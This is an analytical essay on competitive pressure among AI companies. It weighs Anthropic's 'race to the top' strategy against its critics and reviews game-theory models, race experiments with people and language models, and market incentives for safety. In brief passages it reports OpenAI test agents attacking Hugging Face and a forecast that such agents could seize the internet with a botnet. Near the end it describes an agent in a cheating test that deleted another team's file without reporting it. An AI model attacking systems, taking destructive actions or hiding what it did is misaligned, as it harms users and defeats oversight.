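Amodei wrote in his November essay that developers can never reduce the risks "to precisely zero" but can make them very small. This is reasonable, since nobody could build anything if "unsafe" meant any risk at all. But if it means too much risk, the argument requires a figure for how much is too much, and neither the Charter nor the statements from Safe Superintelligence and OpenAI contain one.

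Some invented numbers show why the company's figure might be higher than the public's. Suppose a year's delay would cut the chance of a catastrophe that killed everyone from 3% to 2%. With more than 8 billion people alive, that would save over 80 million lives on average, so the world should be willing to give up a great deal for the delay. For the chief executive, the delay would remove a one-in-a-hundred chance of dying, a risk some mountaineers take without being paid. The company would certainly lose a year's progress, and might lose its lead. It would therefore bear most of the burden of caution and get only a tiny share of the benefit.

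Amodei recognises the temptation. According to Quartz, he wrote in a January 2026 essay that the trillions of dollars at stake in AI are the "trap". By September his company was preparing to sell shares and, as Karpf noted, boasting of a potential $30 trillion market.

Anthropic's description of the danger depends partly on who is asking. *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) reported that the company's share prospectus warned of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". When the television journalist Anderson Cooper asked Amodei in September whether AI could kill all humans, the closest Amodei came to answering was to say that the chance of things going wrong was "not all that high". In *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals* (So8res, 2026), Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, recounts the exchange as an evasion. Both statements can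 be true, since even a small chance of extinction deserves a warning, but an investor who hears "not all that high" has little reason to ask for a delay.

Uncertainty is not always a reason to go ahead. Lawfare, a legal affairs publication, quotes Amodei as saying that the search for evidence of danger must be honest enough that it "could also turn up evidence of a lack of danger". This is a good standard, but commercial pressure makes it hard to meet, because a company that loses money with each week of testing will find it easier to stop testing after a reassuring result than after a worrying one.

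### A less careful rival may build it anyway

The argument compares an unsafe superintelligence with none at all, but a company that expects somebody else to build one will compare its own with its rival's. OpenAI's Charter promises to help a careful rival but does not cover a careless one. Amodei's answer to a careless rival is to compete. He wrote in September that not building the technology deprives humanity of its benefits or "simply places AI in the hands of authoritarian powers".

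Whether this is a good reason to join the race depends on how much the company's entry speeds up everyone else. Suppose a careless company, left alone, has a 20% chance of losing control of its superintelligence. If a careful company with a 10% chance joins the race and is equally likely to win, the overall risk falls to 15%. But if the competition makes both companies hurry and adds five percentage points to each one's risk, the overall risk is 20% again and the careful company's entry has achieved nothing. If hurrying adds more than five points, its entry has made things worse.

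AI companies have long called each other careless. OpenAI's founders wanted to reach AGI before Google. Former employees told Nolan that Anthropic's founders left OpenAI mainly because they felt its leaders did not take safety seriously enough. Each time, people worried about an existing laboratory started another, and the number of competitors grew.

Soares says he is unsure whether building a dangerous technology is moral if you can do it more safely than your competitors. But he is confident that anyone who does so has an even greater duty to do everything they can to "change the circumstances" that seem to make it necessary. OpenAI's leaders now partly agree. OpenAI wrote in 2026 that technical work inside individual laboratories "will not be enough" and that the industry needs shared standards, including on when to slow down or stop. Altman and Brockman added that OpenAI had paused its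 most capable models in September "at a real competitive cost". If every company faced the same limits, none could justify going faster by pointing to a careless rival.

### No single step looks like the dangerous one

A company moves toward superintelligence by repeatedly deciding to train a model somewhat better than the last one, which was fine, so it never makes a single decision to build superintelligence. OpenAI calls its version of this iterative deployment. It releases each new level of capability so that society can get used to it and OpenAI can learn from what goes wrong. Altman traces the method to GPT-2, an early language model that OpenAI hesitated to release in full because of a worry he now calls "misplaced".

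Gradual release is sensible if the dangers also grow gradually, since small failures then give warning of larger ones. Mowshowitz challenges this assumption in *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy* and says OpenAI makes it explicitly. If AI progress involves sudden changes in kind, a safe release this year is poor evidence that next year's model will be safe. The comfort Altman draws from GPT-2 is limited for the same reason. GPT-2 shows that people can worry too early, but it could barely write a coherent page, so its harmlessness is almost no evidence that a superintelligence would be safe.

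Amodei made a similar point about timing. He thinks it made little sense to pause AI in 2023, when models were too weak to teach researchers much about how powerful ones might go wrong. He wrote that it would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. By September 2026 he had changed his mind about slowing down, for two reasons. One was that AI had been advancing much faster since about that summer, mainly because of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems. The other was that OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face.

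Amodei wrote that it would be easy to dismiss the attack because nobody was hurt and the damage was small. He worries that within six to 12 months a similar group of agents could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. That is only a forecast, but the agents in the attack were part of a test rather than a product, so a company that considers safety only at release would have missed the danger.

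### Anthropic's middle way

Amodei argues that if refusing to build hands the field to others and building too fast is reckless, a careful company should look for a "middle way". Anthropic would build carefully, succeed commercially, and "make safety something on which AI companies compete". He calls this a race to the top. By this he means showing that responsible practices are possible and using market-like forces to spread them, not building safe AI before others can build unsafe AI.

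Amodei describes several ways this might happen. Other companies can adopt safety techniques that Anthropic publishes. Detailed public analyses of risk can improve oversight of the whole industry. The most concrete way is recruitment. When someone joins Anthropic because of one of its responsible practices, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down. After a few candidates do, he says, those companies "almost without fail" become much more interested in the practice. Customers and journalists sometimes have a similar effect.

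This is plausible, because AI companies compete fiercely for researchers. But Amodei has an obvious interest in people believing it, and he names neither the practices nor the companies that copied them. The mechanism should also work best for practices that recruits can see and that require little sacrifice. A rival can publish a safety report to please a candidate far more easily than it can give up six months of progress.

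Events in the autumn of 2026 offer some support. Altman and Musk both responded favourably to Amodei's September call for slower development. Amodei says that the White House Accord on Super Intelligence encouraged other companies to accept embedded evaluators, as Anthropic had done. OpenAI's proposal for limits, published on 30 November within hours of Amodei's second essay, is weak evidence because OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had suggested the same measure of progress a week before, and the Hugging Face attack had given OpenAI its own reasons for alarm.

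Amodei argues that Anthropic can do more to raise other companies' standards if it leads, but admits that "being ahead also accelerates the field". He believes that the company's record justifies the strategy overall and that it has often given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission. His November essay included a delay to the next model and proposed laws to require risk assessments and outside testing, limit the speed of recursive self-improvement and pace development. He still rejects a general pause as infeasible and undesirable.

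### The case against Anthropic

On 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, published *The MisAnthropic Statement*. Its signers say that Anthropic warns that self-improving AI could escape human control but is racing "to build it first". They also say that the company uses its reputation for safety to attract investors and staff, but has weakened its safety pledges and lobbied for regulation that serves its own interests. They conclude that Anthropic "is not a safe AI company".

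The Center for AI Safety's announcement, *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026), challenges what it presents as a gap between the company's branding and its conduct. Constantin (2026), in *‘Not a safe AI company’*, lists the nonprofit's charges. The nonprofit says that Anthropic tells the public self-improving AI is a danger but tells investors it is a core advantage. It also says that in February the company dropped its unilateral commitments to pause from its Responsible Scaling Policy, its safety framework, and that it lobbied to weaken AI safety bills.

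*AISN #86* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that more than 1,000 people had signed by 24 November. They include the economist Oliver Hart and the physicist Sheldon Glashow, both Nobel laureates, the computer scientist Judea Pearl, the psychologist Steven Pinker, the law professors Lawrence Lessig and Laurence Tribe, and three winners of the Fields Medal in mathematics. Soares signed, as did Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk. So did Guillaume Verdon, who founded a movement that wants AI built as fast as possible.

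The list of signers is impressive but is weak evidence for any one criticism, because they signed for different reasons. Verdon presumably objects to Anthropic's power rather than its speed. Some signers, such as Hugging Face's Thomas Wolf and the xAI co-founder Igor Babuschkin, come from other AI companies and may have commercial reasons to dislike Anthropic. Dan Hendrycks, who runs the Center for AI Safety, said that members of the coalition "disagree on almost everything" but all see a danger in any company that mistakes its own dominance for "the greater good".

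The charge about self-improving AI is the most damaging, because Anthropic's own words support it. In September Amodei wrote that companies must pursue recursive self-improvement "very carefully, if at all". Yet in Mowshowitz's reading, Anthropic's share filing describes it as the core of the business plan. The weakened pledges also hurt the case for a race to the top, because companies that copy the leader can also copy it when it lowers its standards.

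Ten days after the statement, an Anthropic spokesperson gave Nolan a general reply to the company's critics, saying that it had sought to create a race to the top and that "we remain true to our vision" of AI that puts safety and humans at the centre. This restates the strategy without addressing any of the charges. Amodei's November essay does more, because a legal speed limit on self-improvement would also bind Anthropic. He implies that Anthropic would accept limits that apply to everyone but should not stop alone. Karpf finds this too convenient. He observed in September that Amodei was very concerned about the risks but not concerned enough to delay the share sale.

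Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Nolan that many researchers he knows consider Anthropic the company most likely "to get everyone killed". That could be true even if Anthropic is also the most careful company, because whichever company leads is the most likely to build a dangerous system first.

### What the two sides disagree about

Anthropic and the safety researchers among its critics agree that AGI should benefit humanity, that an uncontrolled superintelligence would be a disaster, and that nobody should build one unsafely. They disagree about whether a company can recognise an unsafe system in time and whether the world is safer with a careful company in the race than without it, and the argument addresses neither question.

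Tests that could embarrass the company would provide evidence on the first claim. It would help if Anthropic and OpenAI announced in advance which results would make them stop, and if outside evaluators with full access could publish what they found. If a company then stopped after a bad result, it would show that its judgment can withstand commercial pressure. If it instead changed the test or raised the threshold, Karpf would have a strong case that companies cannot regulate themselves.

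The claim about the race is harder to test, because nobody can observe an AI industry without Anthropic. Amodei's theory would be much more convincing if rivals adopted costly safety practices soon after Anthropic did and said in private that this was why, and his critics' theory would be if rivals brought releases forward because of a new Claude model. The best evidence on both points is probably in the rivals' internal emails, like those OpenAI published during its dispute with Musk.

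## What do economic models and experiments predict about companies in a race?

The AI industry has no control group, so economists have built simplified models of a race to AGI and worked out what self-interested companies would do in them. Two research teams have also had people and language models play such a race for points.

### A race between two companies

A small example with invented numbers illustrates the basic problem. Two companies compete for a prize worth 100, and each chooses to move either fast or carefully. If both choose the same speed, each has an even chance of winning. A fast company beats a careful one 90% of the time. Speed also raises the chance of a catastrophe that destroys the prize, from 5% if neither company is fast to 20% if one is and 35% if both are.

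A company's average payoff is 100 times its chance of winning times the chance of no catastrophe. Two careful companies get 100 × 0.5 × 0.95 = 47.5 each. If only one is fast, it gets 100 × 0.9 × 0.8 = 72 and the careful one gets 8. Two fast companies get 100 × 0.5 × 0.65 = 32.5 each.

| Payoff to a company that is | Rival is careful | Rival is fast |
|---|---|---|
| Careful | 47.5 | 8 |
| Fast | 72 | 32.5 |

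Going fast gives each company a higher payoff whatever its rival does, so both go fast and each gets 32.5 when it could have had 47.5. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

So far, a company loses only the prize in a catastrophe. Suppose it also loses an amount L, which covers everything else its leaders would mind losing, from the existing business to their own lives. Against a careful rival, a careful company now gets 47.5 − 0.05L and a fast one gets 72 − 0.2L. Being careful is better when 0.15L is more than 24.5, so L must exceed about 163. Against a fast rival, a careful company gets 8 − 0.2L and a fast one gets 32.5 − 0.35L, so the threshold is the same.

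Two fast companies get 32.5 − 0.35L each, which is negative once L exceeds about 93. Both still race when L is between 93 and 163, because a company that slowed down alone would expect to lose even more. At L = 120, for example, each company gets −9.5 if both are fast, 41.5 if both are careful, and −16 if it alone slows down.

The threshold of 163 depends heavily on how much speed helps a company win and how much it adds to the risk of catastrophe. If a fast company beat a careful one only 60% of the time, any L above about 3 would make both companies careful. If instead each fast company added one percentage point to the risk, L would have to exceed 3,710 to make both careful. So leaders who fear dying in a catastrophe may still race if they believe their own speed adds little to the danger.

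### Does a bigger disaster deter anyone?

In *Racing to the Precipice* (2016), an early formal model of this problem, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman argued that strong competition would push AI developers to give up safety for speed. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, point out that developers in that model choose only once, so none can respond to a rival's slowdown by slowing down too.

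*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2026) reaches a bleaker conclusion than the example above, because the size of the disaster makes no difference in its model. Two players, which could be companies or countries, are about to deploy AGI. The first to deploy takes the whole prize. If the AGI turns out to be unsafe, both suffer equally.

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the prize is worth 100, deploying costs 10, the AGI has an 80% chance of being safe, and a disaster would cost each player 1,000. The player who deploys gets 80 − 10 − 200 = −130 on average. The player who waits wins nothing and faces the same disaster, so it gets −200. Deploying is better by 70, and it would still be better by 70 if the disaster cost each player a million, because both payoffs would fall by the same amount. Tan calls the range in which players deploy at an expected loss the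 "suicide region", and it widens as the disaster gets worse.

The disaster doesn't affect the choice because Tan compares deploying with letting a rival deploy an equally dangerous system at the same moment. It would matter if waiting made the rival wait too, or gave safety research more time. It matters in the first example because each company's speed adds 15 percentage points to the risk. Tan discusses a 2025 study by Abraham, Kavner and Moon that found the opposite, that mutual restraint becomes stable once the harm from unsafe AGI exceeds the advantage of being first. Tan explains that they studied players deciding whether to start racing, whereas Tan's players are already in a race. Together the two results suggest that fear of catastrophe restrains companies most early on, and may fail to restrain them in the last weeks if they believe a rival is about to deploy.

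Tan also shows how concern about safety can speed a company up. Suppose a company thinks its own AGI has an 80% chance of being safe but its rival's has only 70%. It believes that deploying first lowers the chance of disaster from 30% to 20%, which is worth another 100 in the example. The worse the disaster, the bigger this bonus, so the people most afraid of AGI have the strongest reason to hurry if they trust themselves more than their rivals. Tan gives Amodei, Musk and Altman as examples of leaders who justify their speed this way, though they cannot all be right about who is safest.

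Tan proposes two remedies. The first is to make developers post collateral, which they would lose if they deployed AGI without an independent safety certificate. The second is to make the winner share the prize. With the numbers above, Tan's formulas give a required collateral of 2,000, which is 20 times the prize, or a required share for the loser of about 49% of the prize. Tan admits that nobody could post enough collateral to match the damage from global ruin, but argues that smaller sums would still help.

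Tan also predicts that a limited disaster would not slow the race, because the prize would be as large as before. Amodei gave the attack on Hugging Face as one of his two reasons for wanting to slow down, which is some evidence against Tan's prediction. But the prediction is about what companies do, and a company gives up much less by calling for slower development than by delaying.

### Are more companies more dangerous?

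*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models how the number of competitors affects the danger. Each company divides limited resources between speed, which improves its chance of reaching AGI first, and safety, which lowers the risk of doom but delays AGI. In the model, when the same total resources are spread over more companies, a larger share goes to speed, so AGI comes sooner and is more dangerous.

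In the model, each company expects to gain from achieving AGI as long as the number of companies stays below a critical level. Beyond that level, companies keep racing even though achieving AGI has a negative expected value, as in the first example when L is between 93 and 163. Dziuda explained in the University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* that a catastrophe would hit a company whether or not it had taken part, so companies "may as well participate and hope to be the one that wins".

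Giving each company more resources, such as money from investors, always brings AGI closer, but the effect on safety depends on the number of competitors. With few competitors, extra resources can make AGI safer, because each company can afford to spend more on both speed and safety. Past the critical number of competitors, they make AGI more dangerous. Nobody knows whether six companies is too many, because that depends on the value of winning and on how much safety a given budget buys.

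The model may also explain why AI companies ask for regulation. Bueno de Mesquita told the university that companies may support industry-wide rules because common limits relieve the pressure to sacrifice safety. In November, Amodei asked for laws that would slow every company but refused to stop alone. A company under this pressure would likely take that position, but so would one that wanted to look responsible without giving anything up, so the position by itself is weak evidence of sincerity.

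### How much faster do companies go when they race?

In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) estimates the harm from racing by adding rivals to the model of AI progress from his work on dividing up compute. Three companies each choose a fixed share of compute for capability research. Safety research stays at 5%, and customers get the rest. A catastrophe at any company destroys the value of all three. If there is no catastrophe, one company wins a large commercial prize. A company that is a year ahead of two level rivals wins 55% of the time, compared with a third when all three are level.

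Gan compared this race with a rule that sets the same research share for every company, chosen to maximise their joint payoff. The period in the table runs from when AI can do a programmer's job to when it outperforms top experts.

| Situation | Compute for capability research | Length of the period | Risk of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three companies race | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Two companies race | 11% | 28 months | 53% |
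| Four or five companies race | 95% | 15 months | 81% |
| Three companies, but speed does not affect who wins | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| Common rule, at most a year's delay | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |

The gap between racing and the common rule comes from how a company weighs one more month of delay. Waiting reduces the value of its profits by 0.25% because they arrive later, and by another 2.5% because the company is less likely to win the prize. One company's delay also removes only a third of the danger that a delay by all three would remove. So the company will wait only if a month's delay by all three would cut the total danger by at least 3 × 2.75%, or about 8.3%. (Gan measures danger on a scale that is close to probability when the numbers are small.) Under a common rule, no company loses ground to a rival, so a cut of 0.25% is enough. A racing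 company therefore needs a cut 33 times as large before it will wait.

Gan asked how much of the extra risk comes from the contest for the prize and how much from companies sharing the danger. Removing the contest, so that speed no longer affects who wins, would eliminate 91% of the extra risk. But if each company first had to count all the danger its own research creates, removing the contest would eliminate only 39% of the original extra risk. Each force makes the other worse, so no single figure for the contest's share is right. Gan's average over the two orders of removal is 65%.

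The 18 months and the 75% are the same borrowed assumptions as in Gan's other model. Gan also assumed that racing companies put half their compute into capability research, and set the strength of the competition to produce that share. The model estimates how much slower and safer the companies would be under a common rule, but it can't be used to test whether companies race, because it assumes they do.

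With a starting risk of 25%, the common rule lowers the risk to 3.8%, and the contest explains 44% of the gap on average. At starting risks below about 12%, no strength of contest makes companies choose the assumed research share. This is a difficulty for the model because the surveys of AI researchers Gan cites give median risks of 5% to 10%, below that threshold. Gan argues that a race at full speed should be more dangerous than the average future those researchers had in mind. That is reasonable, but it doesn't establish what the starting risk should be.

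A more basic assumption is that safety research done during a delay reduces the danger. In Gan's model, a year of it removes about 64% of all later danger. If safety research were useless, slowing down would only keep people exposed for longer, and even the common rule would not slow anyone down. People who think today's safety research will be useless for superintelligence should therefore expect much less benefit from delay than Gan does, unless the delay lasts until someone finds a better approach.

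The model also greatly understates what delay would cost the companies. It leaves out sales and compute bills, so a common delay of a month costs them only 0.25%. Under the common rule, they would spend nearly six years using almost all their compute to serve customers, and their models would improve very slowly. Anthropic probably could not pay its compute bills that way. The version that limits the delay to a year is more realistic, and it leaves a 47% risk.

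Gan's most surprising result is that open source could slow companies down as much as the common rule would. If every company published its capability findings immediately, none could get ahead, so they would all slow down even without a rule. Gan acknowledges that in practice companies publish late, keep some research private, and cannot stop foreign rivals from reading what they publish.

### What one careful company achieves

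In Gan's model, if one of the three companies alone adopts the common rule's research share, its two rivals cut their shares from 50% to 35%, and the risk of catastrophe falls from 75% to 57%. That reduction is only 27% of what the rule would achieve if it applied to all three. If one company takes the milder step of cutting its research share to 10%, the risk falls to 68%, compared with 52% if all three do so.

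This is the best support in the models for Amodei's refusal to stop alone. By Gan's formula, the careful company's chance of winning the prize would fall from a third to about 1%. But its restraint would still reduce the chance of a catastrophe by 18 percentage points, which is an enormous amount. A company that put humanity first and believed Gan's numbers would have to consider giving up the prize for that. Restraint by one company is not pointless in the model, though it is bad for the company's shareholders and reduces the risk much less than a common rule would.

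The models differ on how rivals respond when one company slows down. In the model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, competitors should slow down too if one company convincingly commits to caution, according to the University of Chicago. In Gan's model, when one of three companies slows down slightly, the others slow down if the prize is worth more than three times the rest of a company's value and speed up if it is worth less. Gan's baseline sets the prize at exactly three times that value, so rivals respond only to a large slowdown.

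In Gan's model, safety research lowers risk much more when companies also face a common speed limit. If every company raised safety research from 5% to 25% of compute, with the other 75% going to capability research, they would feel safer and race faster. The risk would fall only to 54%. Adding a common speed limit would lower it to about 4%. Gan therefore expects the White House accord of September 2026, which asks for safety audits but sets no speed limit, to leave the pace of the race unchanged.

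None of this directly tests Amodei's idea of a race to the top, which is supposed to work because recruits, customers and journalists reward good practices. The models leave out recruits and customers who prefer careful companies. If caution attracted enough of either, it would improve a company's chance of winning, and the first example would have a different result.

### When might rivals slow down without a rule?

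In Gan's model, companies pick a research share and stick to it, so they cannot punish a rival for speeding up or reward it for slowing down. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, two companies can watch each other and change speed at any time. Safety knowledge advances steadily, but more slowly than a company moving at full speed. There is no risk while the leading company's AI stays within what safety knowledge can handle. Once the AI goes further, a disaster can happen at any moment and would end both companies' profits.

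What happens depends on how dangerous it is to run ahead of safety:

- If the danger is low, both companies race. The profits from faster progress outweigh the risk even when they share those profits.
- If the danger is high, racing forever is no longer stable. Even against a rival that never slows down, the leading company does better by holding back for a while.
- In between, both outcomes are stable. Two companies that expect each other to hold back will do so, and two that expect each other to race will race.

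Let α be the rate at which a company's own progress raises its profits, β the rate at which its rival's progress lowers them, and g the speed of safety progress as a fraction of full speed. Of the two outcomes, only racing is stable when the danger is below (1 − g)(α − β), which is what each company gains when both run ahead of safety. Racing stops being stable when the danger exceeds (1 − g)α, which is what a company gains from its own extra speed. With α = 2, β = 1 and g = 0.5, these boundaries are 0.5 and 1.

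Fudenberg and Koh work through an example with these values and a danger of 0.9. Waiting for a rival that is determined to race would lower the value of a company with a small lead by about 1.5%, so the company races. If it could count on the rival to hold back after catching up, it would wait, and both would be better off. The danger and the profits are the same in both situations, and only the companies' expectations of each other differ.

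If the real industry is in this middle range, public statements matter. Amodei's call for slower development in September and the favourable responses from Altman and Musk changed no company's costs, but they may have changed the companies' expectations. If the danger is low, the same statements would have no effect.

A company is also more likely to hold back if it values profits ten years away almost as much as profits today, because it has more to lose from a disaster. Commercial pressure makes holding back less likely, because a company that must pay for its compute next year cannot afford to be patient. Faster safety progress makes it more likely, partly because companies then give up less by staying within the safe limit.

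Secrecy makes restraint harder. Companies use new models internally before releasing them, so a company could speed up and build a lead before its rival noticed. Fudenberg and Koh find that in the middle range, companies can keep holding back only if rivals would notice soon enough. Outside evaluators who work inside a company could shorten the delay by reporting on unreleased models. This is a different benefit from the one Amodei emphasised. Even an evaluator with no power to stop Anthropic could reassure OpenAI that Anthropic was not secretly racing.

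The timing of an agreement matters too. If the leading company's technology is already far ahead of safety knowledge, the company keeps racing because it would lose too much by waiting for safety to catch up.

Both companies in Fudenberg and Koh's model know exactly where the safe limit is, which is a great advantage over real companies. Altman and Brockman have proposed limits of this kind without saying where the first one should be. Two companies that disagree about the limit could each accuse the other of racing while sincerely believing that it is holding back itself. Real companies also have to watch more than one rival.

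### People playing the race

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, tested how people behave in such a contest. They recruited 471 people online, of whom 340 finished, and based their main analysis on 338. Each person played as a technology company against one other participant.

In every round, both players chose between safe development, which moved them forward one step, and unsafe development, which moved them one and a half steps and paid more. The game lasted at least five rounds, and each round from the fifth on had a 20% chance of being the last. Whoever was ahead at the end won 100 points, worth £2. But the winner could then suffer a setback and lose everything. The chance of a setback rose with the share of unsafe choices, up to 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the group.

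Players who faced a maximum risk of 10% chose unsafe development 64% of the time, compared with 56% at both 60% and 90%. Before the experiment, the researchers predicted that people would be more careful at 90% than at 60%, and that a person's general appetite for risk would affect their choices, but neither prediction came true. They added the 10% group after seeing how the first players behaved.

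Some unsafe choices made good sense. In a nine-round game with a maximum risk of 90%, a single unsafe choice against a safe opponent was enough to win and carried only a 10% risk of a setback. A player who always chose unsafe against a safe opponent would also win, but would keep only about 12 points on average, while two players who always chose safe would get 59 each. So players gained by being slightly less careful than their opponent, and when both try that, both soon stop being careful.

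The researchers then looked for other patterns. In the clearest one, an unsafe choice by one player roughly doubled the odds that the other would choose unsafe in the next round. This fits Fudenberg and Koh's middle range, where a company's behaviour depends on what it expects from its rival.

The effect in the paper's title is much weaker. After a round in which both players had chosen safe, those who were behind seemed more likely to choose unsafe, but the difference was statistically significant in one version of the analysis but not in another. Among players whose own last choice had been unsafe, those who were ahead were if anything slightly more likely to choose unsafe again. The researchers found these patterns only after their predictions had failed, so another experiment would need to confirm them before anyone relied on them.

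Every player had a rival, so the experiment cannot show that competition made people act less safely than they would have alone. It also left out shared disaster, the feature that matters most in the economic models. Only a winner could suffer a setback, so a player could avoid the danger by losing, whereas a company that lost the race to AGI would suffer the same catastrophe as the winner. An experiment in which one player's recklessness could wipe out both players' earnings would better test Tan's claim that people ignore a shared disaster.

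### Language models playing the race

In *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026) had seven language models play the same game. The share of unsafe choices in the first five rounds ranged from 17% for OpenAI's GPT-5-nano to 83% for Google's Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite, compared with 56% for people. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 chose unsafe development 22% of the time, and its Claude Opus 5 did so 33% of the time.

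A model could choose the unsafe option about as often as people did and still play quite differently. GPT-5.4-nano chose it 54% of the time, but no single factor strongly predicted its choices, whereas people mainly followed their opponent's last move. The researchers also sorted all the games into 11 common patterns. People used all 11, while 95% of GPT-5-nano's games fell into three.

It is also doubtful that every model understood the game. The researchers checked this closely for one small, older model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which was not among the seven. It recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time but worked out how a move changed the state of the race only 22% of the time. Retelling the same game as a different story also changed its choices by as much as 34 percentage points. Newer models would probably keep track better, but sensitivity to wording would be a serious problem in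 using them as stand-ins for executives. Pham and colleagues limit their conclusions to the models and prompts they tested.

### How real companies differ from the players

Company leaders decide under different conditions from players in an online experiment, who have a couple of minutes and play for £2. The leaders have months to decide, advisers to consult and billions of dollars at stake. They can also negotiate, buy a rival or ask Congress for a law, none of which the game allows. They answer to other people too, but the economic models treat a company as a single decision-maker who wants profit. The models therefore cannot show whether a nonprofit foundation, a board of trustees or a group of worried employees would change the company's choice.

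The models also treat safety mostly as a cost, so their predictions apply best to precautions that customers would never notice.

Researchers can't estimate the chance of a catastrophe by studying existing companies, because there has not been one to study. But they could measure how much a lead is worth, which in the first example moves the threshold for careful behaviour from 163 to 3. So far a lead has been worth less than the models assume. OpenAI was selling a product before Anthropic existed, yet Karpf thinks Anthropic is now winning. That would be reassuring if leads stayed worth this little, but companies that expect AI to start improving itself have reason to think they won't, because a lead of a few months could then grow until nobody else could catch up.

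## When does safety pay, and when does it cost sales?

Safety can be a selling point as well as a cost, because a business that builds AI into its own service pays when the AI goes wrong. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger after the chatbot on its website gave wrong information about discounts for bereaved travellers. The tribunal held the airline responsible for everything on its website, including the chatbot. An airline that is liable for its chatbot's mistakes has good reason to pay more for one that makes fewer.

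Accidents can also hurt the AI company directly. Harrison Rolfes, an analyst at the research firm PitchBook, said in Morningstar's *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky* that they can lead to legal liability, tighter regulation, higher security costs, slower deployments and lost trust among business customers. But he also told investors to watch whether stronger safeguards could slow Anthropic's releases or limit what it earns from its best models.

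### One provider and several competing customers

Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, worked out how much safety the profit motive produces by itself. In the model, one company provides a language model to several businesses that compete with each other, such as travel agencies that use it to answer customers. The chatbot saves the agencies money, but sometimes it gives bad legal advice about a cancelled booking, which costs an agency its reputation or a fine. Everyone maximises their own profit, in this order:

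1. The provider decides how much safety training to do.
2. Each agency bargains separately with the provider over its fee.
3. Each agency decides how much more safety training to do with its own data.
4. The agencies compete for travellers.

A travel agency's cost per sale is a + b/(k + n^ρ)^β, where n is the provider's safety training and k is the agency's own. The constant a is the cost with a perfectly trained model, and b is the extra cost of accidents with only basic training. A higher β means that accidents fall faster as training increases. The exponent ρ is between 0 and 1 because the provider's general examples are less useful to the agency than its own.

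Each agency adds training examples until the next one would cost more than it saves. If the provider does more training, the agency does less by the same amount, so the total stays the same until the agency stops training altogether.

Agencies usually do more safety training than would maximise the industry's combined profit, because an agency with fewer accidents can take sales from its rivals. If five agencies offer close substitutes (0.8 on Tsoy's scale from 0 to 1), Tsoy's formulas imply that when one agency gains $100 by reducing its accident costs, its rivals lose about $73. The industry gains only $27, but the agency acts on its own $100 gain. If β is 1, each agency does about 1.9 times as much safety training as would maximise combined profit.

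That does not make the chatbots too safe, because joint profit doesn't count the loss to the traveller who misses a refund because of bad advice. Tsoy also calculates a broader measure that adds consumers' gains from their purchases, but it still leaves out the harm accidents do to them.

The provider has a weaker incentive to invest in safety. In the main version of the economic model, it pays nothing for accidents and gains from safety only because agencies will pay more for a safer AI model. If both sides have equal bargaining power and the fee is a flat subscription, the provider gets half of what each agency gains. With ρ at 0.5, it does only about a quarter of the safety training that would be best for the industry. If it charges by usage instead, it does about an eighth. Each dollar of usage fees reduces an agency's profit by about $1.41, because the higher cost per sale also loses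 it customers. Agencies therefore bargain harder when the fee depends on usage.

Together, the agencies would gladly pay the provider to do more training, but each one bargains alone, after the provider has decided how much to do.

As long as travel agencies still train the model themselves, they make up for whatever safety work the provider leaves out. Travellers get an equally safe chatbot, but the industry pays more for it. Gaps in the provider's work are more serious when customers can't fix them. A travel agency can teach a chatbot to stop giving legal advice, but it is unlikely to find out whether the underlying model would help someone build a weapon.

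Making the provider liable does not always improve safety. If a regulator moves existing liability from the agencies to the provider, the provider raises its fees and safety stays the same. New liability, for harm that nobody was paying for, encourages safety training by making accidents more expensive, but discourages it by making the whole business less profitable. The first effect is stronger when training can prevent most of the accidents.

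Tsoy deliberately leaves out catastrophic risk and considers only smaller errors that become rarer at a predictable rate as training increases. Tsoy also assumes that no agency can use AI to drive the others out of business. The model therefore applies much better to today's chatbots than to a race for AGI, in which the winner might take the whole market.

### Do buyers choose the safer model?

Amodei's race to the top depends partly on customers rewarding safety. The best recent evidence on whether they do comes from comparing what businesses buy with how AI models behave in independent tests. In December 2026 the security company Gray Swan published its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which includes a test of how often AI agents cheat on ordinary tasks. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes one case in which someone asked an agent to free up space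 in a shared file store. The agent deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using and finished without reporting it.

The table shows each company's cheating rate and two measures of its sales. Kharazian (2026), in *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1*, used data from the payments company Ramp to count the American businesses that paid each AI company in October. The spending shares come from Menlo Ventures' *2026* (2026) and cover models that businesses build into their own software. Menlo is an investor in Anthropic.

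| Company and model tested | Runs in which the agent cheated | Businesses paying the company | Share of business spending on models |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% | 40.6% | 31% |
| Anthropic, Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% | 44.8% | 55% |
| Google, Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% | – | 9% |
| xAI, Grok 4.7 | 50.9% | 6.3% | – |

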